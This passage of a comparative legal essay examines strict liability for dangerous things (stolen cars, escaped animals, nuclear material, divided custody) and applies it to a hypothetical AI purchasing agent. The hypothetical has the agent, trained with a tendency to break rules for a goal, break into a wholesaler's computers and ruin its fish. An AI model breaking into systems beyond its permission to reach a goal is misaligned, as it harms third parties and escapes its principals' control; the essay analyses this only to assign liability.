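Later French cases about children are harder to reconcile. In *Gabillet*, decided in 1984, a three-year-old fell from a makeshift swing with a stick in his hand and injured a playmate's eye. The court held that he had use, direction and control of the stick, whether or not he could understand what he was doing. But in 2020 the court accepted that an eleven-year-old had not acquired custody of a gun he found in a neighbour's basement. *La responsabilité du fait des choses* quotes the reasoning that a child of that age could not be considered to have gained the powers of direction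 and control over the gun.

An eleven-year-old can direct a gun at least as well as a three-year-old can direct a stick. The more important difference may be that the older boy had shot himself, and the gun's owners were trying to defeat his claim by arguing that he had custody of the gun. Both decisions favoured the injured child, which supports the course text's view that French judges use custody partly to reach a suitable defendant.

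Animals are a better test than cars because they act on their own even when nothing is wrong with them. Article 1243 of the French civil code makes an animal's owner, or the person using it, liable for damage it causes, even if it has strayed. To identify an animal's keeper, German courts look for the person who makes decisions about it, pays for its upkeep out of their own interest and bears the risk of losing it. The keeper is liable for the animal's unpredictable, independent behaviour, so a horse that suddenly kicks a passer-by is a typical case for strict liability. If the horse is a working animal, the keeper can avoid liability under German law by proving due care.

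English judges had reached a similar position on dangerous species before the Animals Act. In *Behrens v Bertram Mills Circus* (1957), a trained elephant went after a dog that had barked at it and knocked down a booth, injuring a performer. The judge held the circus liable even though he accepted that the elephant was tame. For ordinary animals, the Act requires knowledge instead of control. The keeper, or an employee in charge of the animal, must have known about the characteristic that made it likely to do the damage, or made any damage it did likely to be severe. A keeper can escape liability if nobody had noticed the animal's dangerous trait.

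German law on driverless vehicles assigns the two kinds of control to different people. According to the Bundestag's research services, a technical supervisor monitors the vehicle from outside and can deactivate it or approve a manoeuvre in an emergency. The supervisor has more control over the vehicle's behaviour at that moment than the keeper, yet is liable only if the victim proves fault. The keeper, whose duties include maintenance and daily checks, is strictly liable. The keeper usually cannot claim force majeure for errors by the vehicle's automation, because such errors are among the risks of operating it.

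These cases are limited guides to AI because, apart from escaped animals, the courts did not have to decide who possesses a thing that continues to act after its possessor has decided to stop it. Trichard lost control for a short time and could decide not to drive again after the accident, and the circus could stop exhibiting its elephant.

### Proving who the possessor is

The claimant has to prove the harm and the thing's part in causing it. French courts presume that a moving thing played an active part if it struck the victim. *La responsabilité du fait des choses* explains that if the thing was still, or did not touch the victim, the claimant must show something abnormal about it. Someone who trips over a chair, for example, could prove that it stood in the middle of a corridor.

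The claimant must also connect the thing to the defendant. In Russia and France, the claimant at first need only identify the owner, who must then prove that possession or custody passed to someone else. This is sensible, because the owner knows who borrowed or leased the thing and usually has any contract. The Russian owner must prove a legal ground for the transfer, and a power of attorney may be enough. The French owner must prove who was actually able to direct the thing's use, which can be uncertain, as the ladder and trolley cases show.

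Even the owner can be hard to identify. In *Case No. 56-KG24-16-K9* (2025), a man damaged a company's Lexus while driving a Toyota registered in his wife's name, and the lower courts ordered her to pay. Russia's Supreme Court sent the case back for a new trial, because registering a car with the traffic police does not establish who owns it. Property that spouses acquire during marriage normally belongs to both of them, so either could have been the lawful possessor. The court added that judges must determine who the possessor is and which side has to prove it, even if neither side has raised the question.

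In Germany the claimant has to prove that the defendant is the vehicle's keeper. The name on the registration is evidence, but the court can find that someone else pays for the vehicle and decides on its use. The question often matters little in practice, because the victim can claim directly from the vehicle's insurer. To prove that the defendant is an animal's keeper under the English Animals Act, the claimant needs to show only that the defendant owned or possessed it. It may be harder to prove that the keeper of a dog or a horse knew about its dangerous characteristic.

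All these rules work better when the claimant can identify someone connected to the thing. A claimant can trace a car's number plate to a name, even if that person turns out not to be the possessor. The wholesaler whose fish spoiled may have only a record of the network addresses from which the agent connected. A presumption against the owner would not help until the wholesaler found out whose agent it was.

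## Who pays when a dangerous thing is stolen, escapes or is abandoned?

The tests of possession work best while somebody is using the thing. After a theft, the person with a right to it no longer decides where it goes, and if it escapes, its old possessor loses it without anyone else taking possession.

When a dangerous thing is stolen, some legal systems make only the thief liable for the harm it does. Others also hold the original possessor liable if he was careless, or if he cannot prove that he was careful. The treaties on nuclear accidents keep the plant's operator liable no matter who took the material. Legal systems differ less about escape and abandonment, where the last person who had the thing usually remains liable for the harm it does.

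### Stolen cars and the Franck decision

On the night of 24 December 1929, Claude Franck parked his father's car in a street in Nancy, in eastern France. Someone stole it and, the same night, hit and killed a postman named Connot. Nobody identified the thief.

The postman's family sued the father, Dr Franck, under the French rule on things in a person's custody. In 1936 the civil chamber of the Cour de cassation sided with them, holding that an owner kept legal custody after a theft because custody came with the right to the car. The appeal court that reconsidered the case refused to follow that ruling, so the case returned to the Cour de cassation, where all the chambers sat together. In December 1941 they ruled for Dr Franck because the theft had deprived him of the use, direction and control of the car, and he therefore no longer had custody of it.

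The decision makes sense if custody means control over use. Once the thief had driven off, Dr Franck had no control over where the car went. Critics objected to the effect on victims. The Connots had a good claim against the thief, but nobody could find him, and they had no claim against the owner under the custody rule.

The decision also treats careful and careless owners alike. An owner whose car is stolen after being left running outside a shop loses use, direction and control as completely as one whose car is stolen from a locked garage. A victim can still sue a careless owner for negligence, but French courts have tended to regard the thief's driving, rather than the owner's carelessness, as the cause of the accident.

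Judges in Cameroon, which had inherited the same article of the French civil code, were less willing to release the owner from liability. In *Arrêt N° 119/P du 8 février 1972* (1972), a man had lent his car to a friend, whose nephew stole it and caused an accident. The appeal court ordered the owner to pay. It reasoned that a theft frees the owner only if he shows that it was unavoidable, and this car had no security key. The Supreme Court of East Cameroon upheld the judgment because it considered custody a question of fact for the lower courts.

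That result is hard to reconcile with Franck, because the owner had already handed the car to his friend when the thief took it. Roger Sockeng, a Cameroonian judge who commented on the case, wrote that it was as if the courts had needed somebody solvent to compensate the victims.

France dealt with the same problem through insurance. Parliament set up a guarantee fund for road victims in 1951 and made motor insurance compulsory in 1958. The insurance must now cover the liability of anyone who drives the car, even without permission. A family in the Connots' position would claim from the stolen car's insurer, which could try to recover the money from the thief. Delebecque lists road accidents, nuclear energy and oil spills at sea among the fields where special rules have displaced the general rule on custody.

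Thieves do not benefit from this insurance themselves. In Cour de cassation (2003), four minors took a car that had been reported stolen almost two months earlier. The driver lost control and injured one of the others, whose mother claimed compensation. The court held that the car's insurer did not have to pay, because the minors had meant to steal the car.

The association responsible for the driver was still liable for what he had done, even though he had run away. A judge had put it in charge of organising and controlling his way of life, and the Cour de cassation held that this responsibility lasted until another judicial decision suspended or ended it. The association had lost actual control over the boy, as Dr Franck had over his car, but its liability depended on a continuing legal duty.

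The common motor insurance rules of Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg exclude the liability of people who took the vehicle by theft or violence. Whether they cover a joyrider who means to return the car therefore depends on whether he counts as a thief. According to papers from a case before the Benelux Court of Justice, French criminal courts long held that taking a car for temporary use was not theft, but have treated it as theft since 1959. Where the insurer is not liable, European Union law allows a national guarantee fund to pay victims instead.

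### When a careless possessor pays as well

Article 1079(1) of *The Civil Code of the Russian Federation* makes the lawful possessor of a dangerous source strictly liable. Article 1079(2) extends strict liability to thieves, whom the first paragraph doesn't cover. If the possessor proves that others unlawfully took the source from him, they are liable instead. If he was also at fault in the taking, for example because he left the source unguarded, the court may hold both him and the takers liable.

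Section 7(3) of the German *Road Traffic Act* follows the same pattern for vehicles. Anyone who uses a vehicle without the knowledge and permission of its keeper ("vehicle holder" in the official translation) is liable instead of the keeper. The keeper is also liable if the keeper's fault made the use possible.

The keeper's fault has to relate to the taking of the car, not to the accident. If a keeper leaves the key in the ignition, a thief drives away carefully, and a tyre bursts through no fault of the thief's, the keeper has to pay for the resulting damage even though his carelessness had nothing to do with the tyre. If he had locked the car and kept the key safe, only the thief would have been liable.

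Under German law, the keeper of a vehicle remains liable when someone uses it without permission if he employed that person to operate it or had made it available to them. For example, if a courier takes the firm's van to a party on Saturday without permission and has an accident on the way, the firm is strictly liable even if it was not careless with the keys, because it had given them to the courier.

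The act also caps strict liability, normally at €5 million for deaths and injuries from one accident and €1 million for property damage. Both caps double if the accident results from the use of a highly or fully automated driving function. Other German laws can impose liability above these caps, so a thief who drives negligently may owe the victim more.

A rule based on the keeper's fault is of little use to a victim who cannot prove that fault, and someone harmed by a stolen car usually does not know where the keys were. Austria has a similar rule, but its Supreme Court has made fault easier to prove. According to OGH (1974), the victim has to prove the keeper's fault but need only describe circumstances in which a keeper would ordinarily be at fault. The keeper then has to prove whatever would clear him, including the precautions he took.

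The same court requires the keeper and people who help operate the vehicle to take the strictest care to prevent unauthorised use (OGH 1978). Under OGH (1996), the keeper is liable if any of them culpably made the taking easier. The keeper and the taker are then jointly and severally liable. An Austrian keeper who leaves a car easy to steal may therefore find it hard to avoid paying, even though the victim formally has the burden of proof.

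Vietnam applies the pattern to dangerous sources in general. LawNet's *Compensation for damage caused by sources of extreme danger in Vietnam* gives the statutory list, which includes motor vehicles, power lines, working factories, weapons, poisons, radioactive substances and dangerous animals. Under Article 601 of the National Assembly of Vietnam's *Civil Code* (2015), whoever unlawfully possesses or uses such a source must pay for the harm. An owner who was at fault in allowing the unlawful possession or use is jointly liable. LawNet's *Regulations on Compensation for damage caused by sources of extreme danger* explains that the same rule applies to someone to whom the owner had lawfully entrusted the source.

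Joint liability can greatly help the victim when the thief cannot pay. Suppose a stolen lorry causes 100,000 of damage, and the thief has no money. In Vietnam the victim can claim the full 100,000 from a careless owner, who then has to pursue the thief. Russian courts generally divide liability between the possessor and the taker according to how much each was at fault. If a court put the possessor's share at 30%, the victim would receive 30,000 and have a worthless claim against the thief for the rest.

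### Proving a high degree of care

Under Article 1242 of China's civil code, a person who unlawfully possesses a highly dangerous object, such as explosives, strong poisons or highly radioactive materials, is liable for the harm it causes. The owner or manager is jointly and severally liable with that person unless they can prove that they took a high degree of care to prevent the unlawful possession.

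Article 1242 changes both the standard and the burden of proof. Suppose a thief takes cyanide from a factory store and poisons a well. A victim who had to prove the factory's carelessness would need to find out who held the keys, whether the alarm worked and how often anyone counted the drums. The factory has that information, and the article requires the factory to produce it. If the records are missing or inconclusive, the factory pays.

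Austrian case law comes close to this result. An Austrian victim has to describe circumstances that suggest fault, and the keeper then has to prove that his precautions met a very strict standard. In China the victim doesn't have to describe such circumstances. This difference matters most when a thief leaves no trace of how he got in.

One objection to Article 1242 is that a court can easily find in hindsight that the owner did not take high care. A theft shows that the locks could be defeated, and the court may conclude that better locks were necessary. If courts always reasoned this way, the defence of high care would almost never protect an owner from liability for theft. It still helps an owner who can prove that they followed a recognised security standard.

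Strict liability without such a defence would also give a solvent owner a reason to buy good locks, since preventing thefts would save it money. The defence mainly affects thefts that happen despite high care. If the thief cannot pay, the victim bears the loss under Article 1242, whereas the owner would bear it under a rule with no defence.

China does not apply this strict approach to stolen cars. Article 1215 of the same code makes the thief liable for a road accident and does not require the owner to prove a high degree of care. Chinese legislators evidently thought that owners of more dangerous things should have to do more to prevent theft.

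### Nuclear material stays the operator's responsibility

Two families of treaties put all liability for a nuclear accident on one person named in advance, the operator of the nuclear installation, whoever caused the harm. Lawyers call this channelling. The older family began with a treaty signed in Paris in 1960, whose current text appears in the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Paris Convention on Third Party Liability in the Field of Nuclear Energy* (2022). The other began with the Vienna Convention of 1963.

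Under the Paris Convention, the operator is the person whom the public authority has designated or recognised as such, so courts don't have to determine who held the nuclear material or decided on its use. A thief cannot become the operator by stealing the material, since no authority would recognise him.

The operator is liable for incidents in its installation and for incidents elsewhere that involve nuclear substances from that installation. The convention has no separate rule for stolen or lost material, so its general rules apply. If the material has been in several installations, Article 5(c) normally makes the operator of "the last nuclear installation in which they were" liable. Another operator can become liable instead by taking charge of the material or by accepting liability in a written contract.

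Suppose a power station sends spent fuel to a reprocessing plant, and a gang steals some of it there and contaminates a town. The reprocessing plant's operator is liable, however good its security was. The power station is not liable, because the fuel had moved to another operator's installation before the theft.

The townspeople also cannot sue the gang for the nuclear damage, because under Article 6, with a few exceptions, "no other person shall be liable". One exception covers individuals who intentionally cause damage for which the operator is not liable, such as damage during a war. The operator can try to recover its money from a thief only if the thief acted with intent to cause nuclear damage or a contract allows it. If the gang stole the fuel to sell it and carelessly contaminated the town, the operator could not recover its money from them under the convention.

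The original Vienna Convention mentions theft only in its rules on time limits. Victims have at most twenty years from the date the material was stolen, lost or abandoned to make a claim. The current Paris text counts from the nuclear incident and allows thirty years for deaths and injuries and ten for other damage. Counting from the incident helps victims if stolen material stays hidden for a long time before it hurts anyone.

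*The 1997 Vienna Convention on Civil Liability for Nuclear Damage*, a commentary published by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), gives two main reasons for channelling liability to the operator. Victims and companies avoid long disputes about which of several firms was to blame. Suppliers and builders also don't need to insure against the same accident, so the limited insurance available can all go to the operator.

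In exchange, states may limit how much the operator has to pay. As the IAEA explains, operators could not insure against the worst possible accidents if their liability had no limit. The treaties set minimum amounts below which a state may not normally put its limit. *Fundamentals of Nuclear Liability and International Framework* (2026), a fact sheet from the World Nuclear Transport Institute, lists them:

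| Treaty | Minimum liability of the operator |
|---|---|
| Paris Convention, as amended | €700 million |
| Vienna Convention of 1963 | $5 million, at the 1963 gold value of the dollar |
| Vienna Convention, as revised in 1997 | 300 million special drawing rights, about $419 million in July 2016 |

A special drawing right is a unit of the International Monetary Fund based on several currencies. The Paris Convention allows lower amounts, down to €70 million for less dangerous installations and €80 million for transport. Operators must carry insurance or other financial security. If that falls short, the state must make up the difference, up to at least the minimum the convention sets.

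A serious accident can cost far more than these amounts. The company that ran the Fukushima plant in Japan has paid over 10 trillion yen in compensation since the 2011 disaster, many times the Paris minimum. Japan, like Germany and Switzerland, does not cap the operator's liability, but the company needed enormous financial support from the Japanese state to pay. Channelling makes it clear whom victims can sue, but the state's guarantee matters at least as much in getting them paid.

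The Paris Convention exempts a nuclear operator from liability for an incident directly due to "armed conflict, hostilities, civil war, or insurrection", such as an invading army blowing up its reactor. Terrorism is not on that list, so the operator would normally be liable if terrorists stole its fuel.

The convention also leaves out finished radioactive sources for hospitals and industry once they are outside a nuclear installation, so ordinary law would decide who pays for an accident with one. In 1987 two men took a caesium source from an abandoned clinic in Goiânia, Brazil, and sold it to a scrapyard, and four people died from the radiation.

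### Escape, abandonment and the last-keeper rule

When a tiger escapes from a private zoo, nobody possesses it. It may not have an owner either, because at common law a person who captures a wild animal can lose ownership when it regains its freedom. If only the current owner or possessor counted as the keeper, a tiger roaming the streets might have no keeper for its victim to sue.

Under section 6(3) of the English *Animals Act 1971*, someone who stops owning or possessing an animal remains liable as its last keeper "until another person becomes a keeper". This last-keeper rule applies whether a tiger escapes from a zoo or the zoo's owner releases and abandons it.

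The rule has to define when someone else takes over as keeper, since a neighbour who shuts the tiger in a garage could look like its new possessor. The Act avoids this by exempting people who hold an animal to prevent damage or return it to its owner. If the tiger breaks out of the garage, the zoo is still its keeper, and people who help don't have to fear paying for any harm it does next.

Under the Act, a thief who takes the tiger becomes a keeper by possessing it. The zoo remains a keeper too, because it still owns the tiger and ownership is enough. Anyone the tiger harms can therefore sue both the zoo and the thief. The Act provides defences when the victim was entirely at fault or voluntarily accepted the risk, and in some cases when the victim was trespassing, but it provides none for theft.

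English law is more lenient towards landowners under the rule in *Rylands v Fletcher* than towards keepers of dangerous animals. In *Rickards v Lothian* (1913), an unknown person blocked a washbasin on an upper floor and left the tap running, and the water damaged a tenant's stock below. The court held that the building's occupier was not liable for a stranger's malicious act. The Animals Act 1971 gives no such defence to the keeper of a tiger that a stranger releases.

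The Dangerous Wild Animals Act 1976, which requires a licence for animals such as tigers, has a narrower definition. Its section 7, *Interpretation*, defines a keeper as someone who possesses the animal, so ownership alone is not enough. The last possessor remains the keeper if the animal escapes, but a thief who takes it becomes the keeper in place of the owner. This definition governs licensing, while the 1971 Act decides who pays for damage. The two laws work together because a licence holder must have insurance against damage the animal may cause.

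Under section 5 of the Scottish Act, *Meaning of a keeper of an animal*, whoever owned or possessed an animal when it escaped or was abandoned counts as its owner or possessor until another person takes over. The section adds that "the Crown shall not acquire ownership" of an abandoned animal. Scots law generally gives ownerless property to the Crown, so without these words a person could make the state the owner of a dangerous dog by abandoning it.

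The last keeper of an abandoned horse can stop being liable for damage it later causes when someone else becomes its owner. Under the *Animals Act 1971*, a landowner in England who finds a stray horse on their land may detain it, but must tell the police within 24 hours. If nobody with a right to the horse claims it within 96 hours of the start of the detention, excluding weekends and public holidays, the landowner becomes its owner. The landowner is then a keeper because they own the horse, so the exemption for people who merely hold an animal no longer protects them.

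The last-keeper rule applies to a particular animal and does not automatically cover its young. The wild boar population in the Forest of Dean, in western England, began with farm animals that escaped or were released. A boar born in the forest has never belonged to anyone or been in anyone's possession, so it has no last keeper. The farmer whose animals started the population may have been negligent, but is not that boar's keeper under the Act.

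Under American law, a person who keeps a wild animal is generally still strictly liable after it escapes, but the liability ends if the animal belongs to a species native to the area and has returned to its natural state. A fox that rejoins the local foxes adds little to the danger people nearby already faced, while an escaped lion in Ohio remains an unusual danger however long it survives.

Losing ownership of an escaped animal is a separate matter from liability for it. In *Mullett v. Bradley* (1898), a sea lion from the Pacific escaped from its owner near New York, and a fisherman caught it about two weeks later, roughly 70 miles away. The court held that the first owner had lost his property in the animal when it regained its freedom, although sea lions do not live in the Atlantic off New York. If liability always ended with ownership, the owner of an exotic animal could avoid liability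 as soon as the animal got far enough away.

Article 1249 of China's civil code makes an animal's original keeper or manager liable for harm the animal causes while abandoned or loose. Under Article 1241, the owner of a lost or abandoned highly dangerous object is liable for the harm it causes, unless the owner had entrusted it to a manager, in which case the manager is liable. If the owner was also at fault, for instance by choosing a manager with no safe place to store explosives, the two are jointly and severally liable.

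Russian law reaches a similar result through its general rules. The defence in Article 1079(2) requires unlawful acts by other people, so a possessor whose dangerous source got loose on its own cannot use it. Under Article 236 of the civil code, an owner who renounces ownership of a thing keeps the duties of an owner until somebody else acquires it.

A dangerous thing often becomes more expensive to look after as it becomes more dangerous, as with an ageing lion or leaking drums of chemicals. If abandoning it ended liability, the owner could save money by leaving it where it would hurt someone. The last-keeper rule removes that incentive as long as somebody can trace the thing to its owner and the owner has money, so it does little to deter someone who dumps unmarked drums at night.

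### Why the rules differ

The severity of the possible harm explains part of the pattern. China requires proof of high care when explosives are stolen, but not when a car is. The nuclear treaties allow no defence of careful security, and neither does English law for a stolen tiger. A stolen car can kill several people, but stolen nuclear fuel could make a town uninhabitable, and few thieves could pay for that damage.

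The severity of the potential harm only partly explains why liability is channelled to the operator. The Paris Convention was also designed to avoid hindering the development of nuclear energy, and channelling protects reactor suppliers as well as victims. A law that aimed only to compensate victims as fully as possible would let them sue the thief and a negligent supplier along with the operator.

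The chance of finding a thief with money matters too. Suppose stolen vehicles each cause 100,000 of damage and only one thief in ten can be found and made to pay. Suppose also that victims can prove the keeper's carelessness in 40% of cases, and that keepers who have to prove high care succeed in only 20%. The keepers can all pay, and nobody has insurance that covers thieves. A victim would then receive these amounts on average:

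| Rule after a theft | Average payment to the victim |
|---|---|
| Only the thief is liable | 10,000 |
| A careless keeper is jointly liable, and the victim proves the carelessness | 46,000 |
| The keeper is jointly liable unless he proves high care | 82,000 |
| The keeper is always liable | 100,000 |

The second figure combines full payment in 40% of cases with an average payment of 10,000 in the other 60%, and the third combines full payment in 80% with 10,000 in the rest. The example shows why Franck was so hard on the Connots, and why a court might strain to find an owner careless.

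If every car must carry insurance that covers a thief's liability, or a guarantee fund pays instead, victims can receive the full 100,000 under all four rules, within the limits of the cover. The choice of rule then mainly affects whether the insurer can recover money from the keeper or the thief. Franck was therefore much less of a hardship for French victims after 1958 than in 1941.

Insurance also makes it easier to hold a possessor liable without fault, because an operator or a licensed zoo can spread the cost over many years. A private owner with no insurance could lose everything because of a theft he had done his best to prevent. That is the strongest reason for excusing careful possessors from liability, but it is weaker where the law already requires them to insure.

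When a dangerous thing escapes, legislators have fewer options than after a theft, because there is no thief to share liability. They can hold the last keeper liable, compensate the victim from public funds or leave the victim to bear the loss. The last keeper brought the danger into the neighbourhood and was in the best position to prevent the escape.

The table sets out the main rules. The last column shows what the original possessor must prove for the theft, escape or abandonment to excuse them from paying. Other defences may still be available.

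| Rule | Who pays | What the original possessor must prove |
|---|---|---|
| France, Franck: theft | The thief | That the theft took away use, direction and control |
| Russia, Article 1079(2): unlawful taking | The taker, and possibly a possessor at fault | That others unlawfully took the source; proof of precautions helps if fault is in dispute |
| German *Road Traffic Act*, section 7(3): unauthorised use | The user, and also a keeper at fault | That the use was without the keeper's knowledge and permission; the victim must prove the keeper's fault |
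| Vietnam, Article 601: unlawful possession or use | The unlawful possessor or user, jointly with an owner at fault | That someone else unlawfully possessed or used the source; the owner must also be free of fault |
| China, Article 1242: unlawful possession of a highly dangerous object | The unlawful possessor, jointly with the owner or manager | A high degree of care to prevent the taking |
| Paris Convention: stolen or lost nuclear material | The operator alone | That another operator is liable for the material, or that armed conflict or a similar event directly caused the incident |
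| English *Animals Act 1971*, section 6(3): escape or abandonment | The last keeper | That another person has become the keeper |
| China, Article 1241: lost or abandoned highly dangerous object | The owner, or the manager to whom the owner entrusted it | For the owner, that a manager had charge of it; an owner at fault still pays jointly |
| China, Article 1249: escaped or abandoned animal | The original keeper or manager | No defence based on the escape or abandonment itself |
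| United States: escaped wild animal | The person who kept it | That the animal is native to the area and has returned to the wild |

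## Who is the possessor when several parties each control part of an AI system?

Several parties can share control of an AI system from the start, whereas a theft or an escape takes control from a possessor who once had it. The four parties behind the purchasing agent shared control of it when it ruined the wholesaler's fish. French judges faced a simpler version of this problem in the 1950s, when they had to decide who had custody of a sealed container that exploded.

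### The exploding oxygen cylinder

A cylinder of liquid oxygen blew up while a carrier in France was unloading it, and an expert could not find the cause. The carrier was holding and moving the cylinder, so custody seemed to have passed to him, but he could not change what was happening inside it. In 1956 the Cour de cassation ruled that an owner who hands a thing to someone else stays liable for it unless that person also gains every possibility of preventing the harm. It regarded the manufacturer as the custodian because the manufacturer had kept supervision and control over these unusual containers.

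French scholars describe the result as divided custody. The manufacturer has custody of the structure (*garde de la structure*), meaning the thing's internal make-up. The holder has *garde du comportement*, literally custody of its behaviour, although the term refers to the holder's control over how they handle and use the thing. A carrier who drops a cylinder on a passer-by's foot is therefore liable, but the manufacturer is liable if the cylinder bursts because of something inside it.

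French courts have kept this division within narrow limits. *La responsabilité du fait des choses* explains that custody in principle belongs to one person. When several people do have custody, they may share all of it, like the minors who smoked together and started a fire with their discarded cigarettes. The Cour de cassation accepted divided custody for a bottle of fizzy water in 1975 but refused it for cigarettes in 2003. Divided custody applies to things with an internal force that can do damage by itself, and a cigarette can't do damage until someone lights it.

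Even within those limits, the division can produce odd results. Farnocchia, a French legal scholar, discusses a cargo of animal feed that caught fire by itself in storage. The cargo-handling company that had stored it seemed to have more use, direction and control of it than anyone else. But the court left open the possibility that the buyer was liable, because the buyer had owned the feed since it was loaded onto the ship. The buyer hadn't made the feed and may never have seen it, so custody of the structure meant little more here than ownership.

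Divided custody also makes it harder for victims to sue, because they must know what went wrong before they know who is liable. In the oxygen cylinder case, nobody ever learned why the cylinder exploded. French legislation has since given victims of defective products a separate claim against the manufacturer. According to teaching materials from the Université d'Orléans, legislators adopted such special rules partly to displace the custody rule. French courts therefore now have less reason to call a manufacturer the custodian of a gas bottle.

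The purchasing agent has an internal force that can do damage by itself, but it is hard to say whether the break-in came from its structure or its handling. The developer's training gave the model a tendency to break rules to reach a goal, the deployer gave it access to the web, and the restaurant owner set the task and the deadline. The model needed both that tendency and web access to do damage.

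The developer of a hosted model has a stronger claim to be the custodian than the maker of a bottle, because it can still change the model quickly after customers have started using it, while the bottle maker has no control after delivery. French courts also treat an owner as keeping custody of a thing that someone else is using if the owner can still control that use. *La responsabilité du fait des choses* gives the example of a company that hires out a vehicle with a driver. A developer that monitors how customers use its model, and can cut them off, is in a similar position.

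### Front-end and back-end operators

In 2019 the Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies considered the terms "owner", "user" and "keeper" unhelpful for digital technology. It proposed strict liability for the operator, the person who controls the risk of running a system and benefits from it. Control could range from switching a system on to determining what it produces.

The experts recognised that a system can have two operators. The front-end operator is the person who primarily decides on the use of the technology and benefits from it. The back-end operator continuously defines the technology's features and provides essential support. The owner of a private driverless car is its front-end operator, and the back-end operator is the producer or another company that keeps the maps and software up to date. A company that runs and updates its own fleet of driverless hire cars is both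 the front-end and the back-end operator.

A front-end operator controls how the system is used, while a back-end operator has as much control over its behaviour as anyone is likely to have. The experts wanted to hold liable whichever operator has more control over the risks, without favouring either kind of control. They rejected benefit as the deciding factor because it is hard to measure. A back-end operator, for example, may earn money from usage fees, the data a car generates or a single upfront payment.

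Control may not be any easier to measure. The restaurant owner could have chosen not to send the agent out, and the developer could have trained it to respect logins. Either choice would have saved the fish, but we have no common scale for comparing them. The experts expected the front-end operator to have more control very often, but less often as technology relies more on central support.

They saw that this would cause uncertainty, so they recommended that legislators name the liable operator in advance. For highly automated cars, it could be the provider that runs the system and enters the car in a national register. If several companies provide back-end services, one would have to be designated for each car. This is similar to how the nuclear treaties name the operator of a plant, except that victims could still bring fault claims against others. The same method could work for AI agents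 if a law required somebody to register them.

This proposal would do little for the wholesaler. The experts wanted strict liability mainly for technology that moves in public spaces, particularly objects above a certain weight and speed, such as delivery robots, and they did not include software that buys fish. Another of their recommendations could help. If several companies cooperate to supply parts of one "commercial and technological unit", and the victim can show that at least one part caused the damage in a way that triggers liability, all the companies should be jointly and severally liable. The victim would not have to show which part it was.

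Whether the parts form such a unit depends on how closely the companies coordinate their marketing, how much the parts rely on each other technically and how specific the combination is. The developer's model and the deployer's agent software could well qualify, and perhaps the host's computers too. The restaurant owner is only a customer, so probably would not belong to the unit.

### The European Parliament's version

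The European Parliament kept the two kinds of operator in its 2020 proposal but dropped the comparison between them. Bertolini explains that all operators of a high-risk system would have been jointly and severally liable, with a right to recover from each other in proportion to their shares. Force majeure was the only defence, so an operator could not have escaped liability by proving that it had been careful or that the system had acted autonomously. Operators would have needed insurance, and the proposal capped compensation at €2 million for death or injury and €1 million for damage to property.

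The Parliament also changed the definition of the front-end operator. Under the experts' definition, the restaurant owner qualifies because he primarily decided on the agent's use and benefits from it. The Parliament required both a benefit and "a degree of control" over a risk connected with the system's operation. Setting the agent's task probably counts as a degree of control, but the owner could argue that the risk in question was hacking, over which he had no control.

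Strict liability would have applied only to systems on a list that the European Commission could update. For other systems, the proposal presumed that the operator was at fault. The operator could rebut this by showing that it had chosen a suitable system and had activated, monitored and maintained it with proper care. A restaurant owner who bought a well-reviewed agent and installed every update might succeed. The deployer would find this harder if it had no way of noticing that one of its agents was breaking into another company's computers.

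Wagner objects that the back-end operator is usually just the manufacturer, since the company that keeps updating a product tends to be the one that made it. In the experts' own example, the back-end operator is the car's producer. Product liability law makes a manufacturer pay only if its product was defective. If the manufacturer also counts as an operator, it has to pay even without a defect, and victims would have little reason to use product liability law. Zech, in *The European Parliament proposal for a regulation on liability*, similarly observes that the Parliament's text does not conclusively settle what manufacturers are responsible for.

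This objection is convincing when a model's developer updates and controls it, but less so when different companies do these things. Suppose a developer publishes its model weights and never updates them, and a cloud company runs a copy for its customers. The developer no longer defines the model's features, and the cloud company provides support but has never defined them. The experts' definition requires a back-end operator to do both, so this model might not have one. The front-end operator would then be liable alone, even though it may understand the system least.

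### One liable operator or several?

Bertolini thinks the Parliament's main mistake was to allow several operators to be liable, because joint liability does not resolve uncertainty about what caused the harm. In Bertolini's example, a man with no arms drives using an AI-controlled bionic prosthesis, leaves the road and dies. The cause may have been a driving error, the prosthesis misreading his nerve signals, poor maintenance, or his missing a maintenance appointment.

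Lawyers often compare such cases to one in which two hunters carelessly fire in the same direction, one bullet hits a third hunter, and nobody can tell who fired it. Many legal systems make both hunters pay, since both did something that could have killed him. Bertolini argues that the prosthesis case is more like not knowing whether the victim was shot, attacked by a wolf or struck by a falling branch. If the driver made a mistake, the maintenance company did nothing that contributed to his death, so it has no liability to share.

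Bertolini reads the Parliament's proposal as making each operator liable only for the risk it controlled. A victim who sued only the maintenance company could lose because the maintenance turned out to be fine, so the victim would have to sue every operator to be safe. The alternative is to make all operators liable simply because they are operators. Bertolini objects that each would then buy insurance for all damage connected with the system, including accidents it could not have prevented.

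The concern about insurance is partly right, in that four policies cost more to administer than one. But the total cost of claims would not quadruple, because an insurer that expects to recover most of a payment from the other operators can charge a lower premium. The extra expense also protects the victim, since one operator's bankruptcy no longer leaves him with nothing.

Bertolini would instead have one operator for each system, just as a product normally has one producer. The operator would be the person who controls the system and benefits by offering products or services through it. In practice, this would be the last such business to come into contact with the victim. It would compensate the victim without any inquiry into causes and could then sue other companies along the supply chain. Force majeure would be the only ordinary defence, although Bertolini is open to an exception for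 victims who were totally reckless. Liability would not be capped, because a €2 million cap is far too high for a smart-home device and far too low for a crash that injures several people.

This works best when the victim is a customer. A patient knows which hospital treated her, and a passenger knows whose taxi he was in. The wholesaler had no dealings with anyone behind the agent, so "the last business to come into contact with the victim" doesn't clearly identify anybody.

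Bertolini also suggests using two categories from the EU's AI Act, the provider and the deployer, and would prefer to make both liable. Under the Act, the provider is whoever puts a system on the market under its own name, which in the fish case is the company that sells the purchasing agent. The deployer is anyone who uses a system professionally, which here is the restaurant owner. Bertolini thinks simple facts would show which of them should pay. It would be the provider if the victim was using a branded product, and the deployer if another business was using the system professionally when the damage occurred. The wholesaler would therefore claim from the restaurant.

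Starting with the restaurant is surprising, because it has the least money and technical knowledge of the four. Bertolini expects the liable party to insure itself, spread the cost through its prices and recover from the companies behind it. The company selling the agent could combine many similar lost cases into one large claim against the developer, but a restaurant with a single lawsuit could not. Holding the seller liable alongside the restaurant, as Bertolini prefers, would solve most of this problem, but there would again be two defendants.

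By contrast, Article 15 of the Commonwealth of Independent States' 2025 model AI law makes the owner, developer and operator of a high-risk system jointly liable without fault. As joint liability is usually understood in these countries' civil codes, a victim can demand the whole sum from any of the three. Member states need not follow the model law. Kazakhstan, for example, gives each role its own duties.

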